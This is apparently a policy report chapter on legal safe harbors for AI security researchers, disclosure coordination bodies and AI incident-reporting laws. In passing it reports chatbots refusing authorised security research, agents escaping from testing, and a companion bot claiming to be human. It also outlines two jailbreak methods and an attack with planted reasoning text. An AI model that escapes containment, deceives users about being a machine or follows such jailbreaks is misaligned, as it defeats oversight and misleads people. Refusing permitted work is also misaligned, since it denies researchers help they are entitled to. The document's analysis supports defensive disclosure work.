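Disclosure policies can also restrict publication. The February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which predates the company's public bounty, asked researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to anyone else until they had received written notice from Anthropic. The company added that it fully supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. But the policy set no deadline, so a researcher who never received the notice could not publish without losing the policy's legal protection. Longpre and colleagues suggest agreeing on a period in advance, usually 90 days, after which the researcher may publish whether or not the company has finished dealing with the vulnerability.

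### What a safe harbor promises

A company can remove much of this risk by offering a safe harbor, a promise not to act against good-faith researchers. Most large AI developers had at least a partial safe harbor in 2024, but none of the seven that Longpre and colleagues assessed offered full protection. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bug bounties and some had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible process for appealing against an account suspension.

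Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue researchers who follow a company's disclosure rules, including those who test for harmful output. The second, a technical safe harbor, is a promise to try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and to reinstate any suspended by mistake. The technical promise matters because legal protection alone does not let researchers test a chatbot if they have lost access to it. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

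OpenAI extended its safe harbor to model vulnerability research and some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the paper, and Anthropic started paying for universal jailbreaks later in 2024. But in February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Anthropic's policy that month excluded adversarial testing of its models but welcomed emailed reports of jailbreaks, so researchers could not be sure that the safe harbor covered the testing behind those reports. Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether researchers had acted in good faith.

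In January 2026 HackerOne introduced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise for AI research that companies can adopt. It covers good-faith testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include harmful answers as well as leaks. A company that adopts it agrees to waive conflicting parts of its terms of service, not to sue or report the researcher, and to confirm on request that she acted in good faith if someone else takes legal action. The promise covers only research that she reports to the company while the programme is active. She may lose protection if she withholds findings until the company pays or copies the system to build a competing product.

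HackerOne's advice also differs from Anthropic's 2025 policy on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne says companies should not be the sole judge, and that if a company and a researcher disagree, both should look to common practice. It adds that a company should not withdraw the protection because of a later disagreement.

It is hard to tell how widely companies have adopted HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research. New programmes get its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Those that do get a badge on their programme page. HackerOne (2026) named Anthropic, Uber and Goldman Sachs among its customers when it announced the scheme, but named no adopters. The scheme is available to HackerOne's customers, but OpenAI, which makes the best-known chatbot, runs its bounty on Bugcrowd and would have to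 write similar terms itself. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to Johnson's requests for comment.

Adopting the safe harbor also doesn't change which flaws a programme accepts. A company could promise not to sue a researcher over a jailbreak and still refuse to read her report about it.

A promise binds only the company that makes it:

| Who could act against the researcher | 2022 Justice Department policy | HackerOne's AI safe harbor, if the company adopts it |
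|---|---|---|
| The company, by suing | No protection | The company promises not to |
| The company, by closing her account | No protection | It waives conflicting terms but makes no specific promise about suspensions |
| Another company whose system she touched | No protection | No protection, though the adopter will confirm her good faith |
| Federal prosecutors | They should not charge good-faith security research | It does not bind them, though the company's permission makes "unauthorised" access harder to prove |
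| State or foreign prosecutors | It does not bind them | It does not bind them |

Researchers also risk legal action from other companies, because serious attacks often cross company boundaries. Hacktron's route into OpenAI began with a flaw in Discourse's forum software, and no promise by OpenAI could have stopped Discourse from suing. GitHub reduces this risk in its bug bounty program. Before it shares details of a report with an affected third party, it tells the researcher and gets the third party's commitment not to take legal action against her. It shares her name only with her written permission. More companies could do the same, since it takes little more than some correspondence.

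### Why companies are cautious

Companies have good reasons for setting conditions. An outsider who confirms a leak has usually seen private data without the consent of the people it concerns. Anthropic's policy therefore told researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw, keep no data and report any that they saw by accident. A company may also have to work out whether the researcher's access counts as a data breach that it must report. HackerOne argues that a safe harbor can help with this, because privacy laws often distinguish between authorised and unauthorised access.

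Testing can also interrupt the service for other users, and a researcher who sends thousands of automated requests looks much like an attacker trying to overload it. Anthropic prohibited denial-of-service attacks and tools that generate a lot of traffic. This rule is workable because researchers can usually show that a flaw exists without taking the service down.

The hardest problem is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Suppose a company's systems flag 10,000 accounts a month for suspicious prompts, and 100 of them belong to genuine researchers. If the company spares everyone who claims to be doing research, and a tenth of the other 9,900 falsely claim it, only 100 of the 1,090 accounts spared, about 9%, belong to genuine researchers. If the company instead spares only people whom a trusted organisation vouches for, and these include 90 researchers and 10 impostors, 90% are genuine.

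Longpre and colleagues propose that universities and non-profit organisations authorise researchers and take responsibility for misuse. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. But people who work alone, such as Azdoufal, may have nobody to vouch for them. An appeals process would help them more, because the company could look at what each person did.

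Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre overstate their case when they claim that safety testing adds no risk, since foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway. A published jailbreak still saves an attacker the work of finding one. Their better argument is that a safe harbor protects only people who follow strict rules, which can include keeping dangerous methods confidential. They also report that many companies' legal teams are wary of promises the law doesn't require, and that several companies said they would not change until the government made them.

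### Models that refuse security work

Researchers increasingly need AI to find flaws, and the companies that make the best models also decide who may use them for this. General-purpose chatbots refuse many requests that look like hacking, while developers offer their strongest security models to selected organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview. A researcher may therefore have a company's permission to attack its chatbot but be unable to get help from her AI assistant.

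The argument for the limit is that a hired tester and a thief would send a model much the same request. Requiring approval for access also gives defenders time to fix bugs. Maintainers had merged fixes for only about a third of the bugs that Trail of Bits had confirmed by August. If everyone had the tools that found those bugs, attackers could look for the unfixed ones while volunteers were still working on them.

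But companies mostly approve people they already know. The approved companies mostly search their own systems and are unlikely to spend much time on another company's talking toy. OpenAI also selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, which Johnson reports can be as little as five to ten hours a year for some members. These testers can find flaws that OpenAI's staff missed, but they are poorly placed to investigate questions that OpenAI has not assigned.

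New state laws could make developers even more cautious. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten bills from seven US states, four of which had become law by August. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. They don't punish researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for authorised security research that uses an AI model.

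Michigan's bill lists a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" among the risks that a developer must address, without mentioning whether the system's owner gave permission. The bill covers only harm that involves more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary security tests come nowhere near that threshold. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, accepts this but argues that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory lead to such harm. Refusing an ambiguous request is the safer choice for the developer.

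Disclose.io calls this argument an inference. Developers already refused such requests before legislators drafted the bills, so the laws may strengthen the habit but did not create it. Legislators could reduce the problem by following Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. An authorised test therefore does not count as a cyberattack. A developer could still refuse to help with the test, but could not cite that definition as the reason.

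The further restricted models such as Mythos are ahead of other models, the more the limit protects users and disadvantages independent researchers. If AISLE is right that cheaper models can find the same bugs, researchers lose little, but the limit also does little to stop criminals. Hacktron's team got into OpenAI's systems with Claude Opus 5 rather than Mythos, so outsiders without the most restricted models can still find serious flaws.

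Developers could narrow the gap by having the model check whether a researcher has permission to test a product instead of refusing to help. If she showed that the company's published bounty covered the product, the model could help her within the bounty's limits. A criminal could point to the same bounty, so the developer would also need to verify the researcher's identity and keep a record of what she did. This would not help her with the companion chatbot, because its maker has published no policy.

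## Coordinating bodies and legal duties

A researcher who reports a flaw to one company may leave it open at every other company that has it. Consumer AI services share libraries, models and training methods, so they share many flaws. MathLive's unsafe default put other websites besides ChatGPT at risk, and one attack template in Gray Swan's late 2025 contest worked on nine models.

A larger example came in October 2026, when AI tools uncovered serious, decades-old vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. Governments and companies took websites offline while they installed fixes. On 17 November the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published a letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of President Trump's task force on AI, about this and other threats. The letter cites a CNN report that the flaw could affect up to 70% of websites.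 That figure is close to the share of websites that use PHP at all, so it is best read as an upper limit. The signatories argue that the country cannot "rely on individual companies to solve a problem that spans the entire digital economy".

A trick that works on nine models has no equivalent of PHP's maintainers, who can release one fix for everybody. The finder has to work out whom to tell, and each company has to hear about the trick, test its own model, and then retrain the model or limit what it can do.

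### The proposed disclosure centre

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel announced a proposal in March 2025, written with 32 co-authors, for an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would receive flaw reports and pass them to everyone affected, so that finders would not have to. The group came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne, Bugcrowd and the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. At present, Longpre and Appel write, many researchers report nothing, and others tell one developer and overlook the rest.

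Suppose a researcher finds that an assistant obeys planted text that imitates the model's own reasoning, the trick with the highest success rate in the late 2025 contest. Under the proposal, she would fill in a standard flaw report with the system's name, the time of the test, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, the company policies it violates, and tags that help staff decide how urgent it is. Because the flaw concerns a model's output, she would also state how often the attack works. If it succeeded in 30 of 100 tries, a staff member who tried it twice and failed would know not to close the report.

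She would send this to the centre, which would work out who else needs to see it. Longpre and Appel list system developers, data providers, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. This step is the hardest because, as they point out, companies build models into their products without telling the public, so nobody has a full list of the services that a flaw affects. The model's developer could help, since it knows its paying customers. OpenAI, for example, suspended its customer FoloToy within a day of PIRG's report. The developer of an open-weight model has no such customer list, because anyone can download the model.

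For sensitive flaws, the centre would then set a date for publication and consider requests for more time. Sharing a report widely makes this harder. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the report before that date and a 90% chance of finishing its fix in time:

| Companies told | Chance that at least one leaks the report | Chance that all finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% |
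| 8 | 8% | 43% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% |

With 50 recipients, at least one will almost certainly be late with a fix. The centre would then have to publish while some services were still open to the attack, or wait for the slowest company. It could reduce both problems by telling model developers first, and app makers once there was a new model version to switch to or a setting to change.

A centre would also save work. If eight companies each check the same report for $200, they spend $1,600 in total, while a centre could check it once for $200 and share the result. But a centre would attract the same flood of AI-written reports that overwhelmed cURL, and it could not stop them by ending a bounty, as cURL could. The announcement does not explain who would pay for the centre or how it could make a company act on a report.

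Longpre and Appel also want developers to accept reports about safety and trustworthiness, not only security. By that standard, PIRG's transcripts of Kumma explaining how to light matches would belong in the system. The toy's maker and the model's developer would both have received them, and other toy makers using the same model could have received them too.

### The bodies that already exist

CERT/CC has coordinated vulnerability disclosure since 1988. Anyone can submit a report, and each report gets a private case page on CERT/CC's platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). CERT/CC invites the affected companies to the case, where they can exchange messages with the finder. It normally discloses the vulnerability publicly 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists.

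CERT/CC has already handled a flaw shared by hosted chatbots. In April 2025 it published a note about two jailbreaks that between them worked on eight companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One asked the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it. The other asked the model how it should not answer a question, then alternated between that and ordinary requests. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks minor on their own, and its note gave users nothing to install. But the note publicly named all eight companies for a kind of flaw that most of them exclude from their bounties.

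The US government added a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in 2026, after AI tools began to find flaws faster than people could sort them. *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June told the Treasury to set up the voluntary clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and ruled out any mandatory licence for AI models. According to Mondaq, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War now manage it. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, can take part. Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws found by AI, removes duplicates, prioritises them and sends the results to software makers and operators. It discloses flaws through VINCE, and CISA tells people with ordinary reports to keep using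 VINCE directly.

| | Who reports | Who sees the report first | What the public gets | Consumer AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed centre | Researchers and users | Every affected company, and government agencies | The report, after a delay | Covered, including harmful answers |
| CERT/CC's VINCE | Anyone | CERT/CC and the companies it invites | A public note, normally after 45 days | Some cases, such as the 2025 jailbreaks |
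| Gold Eagle | AI developers and infrastructure operators that join | The agencies that run it, then software makers and operators | Notices through VINCE | Mostly through the software they share with others |

Gold Eagle could have helped with cases like MathLive or redis-py, which are ordinary software. It offers little to the owner of a talking toy, because toy makers are not critical infrastructure and few of the flaws that matter to a child are in shared code.

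Guariglia (2026), in oral testimony for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned that government agencies might withhold vulnerabilities from the people affected in order to keep them for surveillance. He cited EternalBlue, an attack on Windows that the NSA developed and that criminals used in the 2017 WannaCry outbreak after it leaked. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so the concern applies directly to Gold Eagle, even though the clearinghouse exists to get flaws fixed. A published deadline for telling the software's maker about a flaw would partly address this concern.

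The AI industry has its own exchange, SAFE, which started in August 2026. Members file a confidential report within four business days. Confidentiality should make companies more candid with each other, but it also keeps the reports from users and outside researchers. Members get no legal protection for filing, so a company that fears a lawsuit still has a reason to keep its report short.

CISA is the agency with the most experience of coordinated disclosure, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that it was absent from the newest project, Clayton's task force. The letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published asks the task force to bring in CISA, AI developers, security companies and infrastructure operators. That list omits academics and independent experts, though the letter does call for them to help write guidance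 on defensive AI tools.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

All of these bodies depend on companies taking part, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest attempt to compel them to. According to Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), the Act bars companies that make "products with digital elements" from selling a product with a known exploitable vulnerability. They must also fix new vulnerabilities without delay and notify regulators within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting one.

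The notification duty took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties follow in December 2027. After the 24-hour warning, a company must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It sends these to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public, but it must also tell affected users.

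Whether a chatbot counts as a product under the Act depends on how people reach it. The Act covers hardware and software on the EU market, and any "remote data processing" that the product needs and that its maker designed or took responsibility for. Energize Lab's robot would therefore be covered, along with the cloud systems where Azdoufal found missing login checks. The Act would also cover a phone app and the servers behind it, and AI browsers such as Atlas and Comet. A chatbot that exists only as a website is generally outside the Act, which treats stand-alone online services differently from products.

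ChatGPT is both a website and an app, and Parameter Labs' attack ran in the web versions. OpenAI could argue that the website is separate from its apps, and a regulator could answer that they share the same accounts and servers. The courts have not settled this because the duty is too new.

Even when a product is clearly covered, the company has to report a flaw only if it has reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited it. Researchers who test their own accounts do not trigger this duty, so Parameter Labs' discovery alone would not have required a report. A company that keeps poor logs will also rarely have reliable evidence of an attack.

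There is good reason to require reports only for flaws that attackers already know. In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that early notices would create a government list of unpatched flaws. Spies and criminals would want to steal the list, and governments might be tempted to use it. The narrow trigger keeps the list shorter and less valuable.

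The duties that start in December 2027 may help outside researchers more. Makers will need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, and they must publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix. If they find a flaw in someone else's component, they must tell its maintainer. The companies that the Edinburgh study found had no reporting channel will have to create one if they sell apps or devices in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies, including many toy makers, are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for a first warning.

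### Other duties in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies more clearly to hosted chatbots because it covers personal data however a service is delivered. A company must notify a data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In December 2024 Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because OpenAI had not notified it of the 2023 redis-py leak. OpenAI contested the fine.

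The GDPR's reporting duty starts with a data breach, so a flaw that nobody has exploited can go unreported. The duty also covers little of what PIRG found, since the toys' unsuitable answers leaked no data.

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for AI models on developers of the largest general-purpose models, including those behind the best-known chatbots. These developers must test for "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified external evaluators test a new model, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or the company searches properly and finds nobody suitable. After release, it must give a number of independent evaluators free access to the model.

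The code also addresses some of the legal risk that independent evaluators face. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Anthropic's February 2025 policy set no such limit. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

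These evaluators look for four dangers, namely chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale hacking, and harmful manipulation. Their tests for these could reveal a leak between users' accounts only by accident. Under a smaller duty in the Act, the makers of nearly all chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The Character.ai bot that answered "Yes, I am" when Phillips asked whether it was human would be a test of that rule.

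### State laws in the US

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* describes transparency, safety and incident-reporting duties for developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, which the state's attorney general can enforce with civil penalties. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Like the Michigan bill that worried Disclose.io, the RAISE Act is aimed at catastrophes. In November 2025, before the governor signed the bill, Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* explained that it would require companies that spend over $100 million on training to publish and follow a safety plan, disclose critical incidents, and hold back models that their own tests found unreasonably dangerous. OpenAI would have had to plan for a model that helps someone build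 a weapon, but the law would not have prohibited Bondu from leaving its console open.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor can see material that outside researchers cannot, including logs, the backlog of known flaws and the list of duplicate reports. How much an audit helps users will depend on who chooses the auditor, whether the audit covers leaked conversations, and how much of the result the company must publish.

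| Law | What a company must report | Chatbot on a website | Chatbot in a phone app | Talking toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, duties for the largest models | A serious incident involving the model | If its developer is covered | If its developer is covered | The model's developer only |
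| RAISE Act | A safety incident at a frontier developer | If its developer is covered | If its developer is covered | The model's developer only |

Until December 2027, none of the four requires a company to tell anyone about a serious flaw that a researcher found and the company has fixed, if nobody is known to have abused it. Most of the ChatGPT flaws that outsiders have published fit that description. After that, the Cyber Resilience Act will require companies to publish such flaws in apps and devices, but probably not in a chatbot that exists only as a website.

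### Leniency for breached companies

The US has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, and in autumn 2026 the administration sent mixed signals about creating one. On 4 October Trump set up a task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton was considering mandatory reporting and told developers whose AI hacks other people's websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

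At a meeting on 12 November the task force offered relief instead, but accounts differ on who would get it. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes a request that regulators take no enforcement action against companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. The official statement starts from the premise that risks have changed for organisations whose protections were reasonable a short time ago. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg and an unnamed official, reports that the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents, and that agencies should limit liability for 12 months, perhaps longer. In CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a spokesperson referred to critical infrastructure providers.

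If the relief covers only infrastructure, it excludes companion apps and toys. If it covers any company breached by attackers using AI, it could apply to almost every future chatbot breach, since most attackers will use AI.

Fear of punishment does keep companies quiet, so leniency could bring in more reports. But this depends on the terms. Suppose a company discovers a breach that nobody else knows about, and there is a 20% chance that an outsider will reveal it. If the breach becomes public, the company loses $10 million in customers, and the regulator's normal penalty is $5 million. With these invented numbers:

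| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal penalty for everyone | $15M | $3M |
| No penalty for anyone | $10M | $2M |
| No penalty for companies that report | $10M | $3M |
| The same, and the report stays confidential | $0 | $3M |
| No penalty for companies that report, $60M for hiding a breach | $10M | $14M |
| No penalty for companies that report, 80% chance of outside discovery | $10M | $12M |

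Staying silent costs a company less than reporting in the first three rows. Waiving the penalty for everyone does little, because a company that hides its breach benefits too. The reports in the fourth row reach the regulator but not users. A public report costs less than silence only if the penalty for concealment is heavy or discovery is likely.

The summer's incidents support the last row. CNA reports that OpenAI and other AI companies took weeks or months to disclose that agents had escaped from testing, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had found the escapes. Protecting researchers from lawsuits may therefore lead companies to report more than leniency does.

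Leniency can also weaken a company's incentive to prevent a breach. In the earlier spending model, a company that bears $10 million of a $40 million harm spends $1.6 million on security and has a 10% chance of a breach. If regulators waived $4 million in penalties from that $10 million, the company would spend $1.1 million and the chance would rise to about 17%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the proposed relief lasts a year and does not bind states, European regulators or customers who sue. Companies that expect an extension would have more reason to spend less on security.

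The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the most important regulator for consumer AI because it can act against companies that mislead consumers or treat them unfairly, including through poor security. In 2018 the toy maker VTech paid the FTC $650,000 to settle charges over its collection and protection of children's data. Shorouk News reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the task force and attended the November meeting, and that the FTC had recently taken steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety. If the FTC applied the recommendation broadly, an American toy maker with an open console would no longer face action from the federal agency most likely to pursue it.

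The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies from lawsuits over threat information they share in the approved way, and Mondaq notes that it also offers protection from regulatory enforcement. The Act does not excuse the weak security that allowed a breach. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported in mid-November that Congress had extended the Act only until early December. Renewing it for several years would encourage reporting.

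In Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026), Robert Knake, a former deputy national cyber director, suggests a narrower kind of relief. It would protect companies that have done certain basic things, such as using the latest secure version of each open-source package, and hold the others liable. This would keep the incentive to do the basics but excuse some avoidable flaws. A website running the newest MathLive in mid-October 2026 would have met Knake's package requirement with the dangerous default in place. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist on the same panel, doubted that such a scheme would be easy, because AI changes the threat. An attacker can now make a company's own systems misbehave by talking to them, and a package-version requirement doesn't cover that kind of attack.

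The case for leniency also assumes that attackers overwhelmed reasonable defences. Skadden expects breached companies to struggle to make that argument in court, because governments and industry have warned so prominently about AI attacks. An industry coalition took the warnings as a reason to do more, and argued in an open letter that existing security practices may no longer be enough (National Law Review, *Cybersecurity Coalition Calls for Collective Action as AI Changes the Threat Landscape*).

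### Advice to lawmakers and objections to mandates

In *EFF to Lawmakers* (September 2026), Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly urge legislators to concentrate on risks that real incidents have demonstrated. They argue that longstanding practices, such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring, could have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face or reduced the damage. They say new laws should close gaps in existing ones so that AI companies cannot take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

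This is good advice for consumer services, where the failures have often been basic. Nobody needed advanced AI to open 302.ai's storage or log in to Bondu's console. A law on models that could cause catastrophes would have covered neither failure, while a rule requiring login checks on children's data would have covered Bondu's. The advice is weaker on prompt injection, because no longstanding practice prevents it. Lawmakers could still limit what an assistant may do after reading a stranger's email, much as David C recommends.

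Industry's main objections are that rules slow innovation, drive companies elsewhere and differ from state to state. *White House Executive Order* (Payne, 2025) describes how the Trump administration adopted the last objection in December 2025. In its order, the administration complains that a patchwork of state laws burdens AI companies, particularly start-ups, and sets up a group of government lawyers to challenge such laws in court. The objection has some force, because a five-person company that sells an app in every state could face dozens of different reporting forms and deadlines, leaving it less time for repairs.

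Objectors also point out that companies understand their own systems better than any regulator does. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accepts this in the Transformer article but argues that cybersecurity has shown that enforcement is still needed, because companies otherwise compete by cutting corners. He cites the state attorney general's settlements and court victories over poor data security. These are a fair precedent, although they do not show how many breaches the rules prevented.

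EFF opposes any federal law that would override stronger state ones, arguing that such a law would favour a few rich companies that want to write their own rules. The federal law that the December order asks for would not override state child-safety rules, so states could probably keep regulating AI toys and companion apps that children use, even if Congress stopped them from regulating the largest models.

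Legislators have mostly answered the complaint about start-ups by exempting small companies, as the RAISE Act does with its focus on frontier developers. This makes sense for catastrophic risk, because only a few companies can train the most dangerous models, but it leaves out much of the problem of leaked conversations. The companies that ignored Cybernews and Azdoufal were small, and a few people can run a service that stores millions of private chats. A lighter duty based on the amount of personal data a company holds would reach them. It might require a working address for reports, a reply within a week and a notice to users after a leak.
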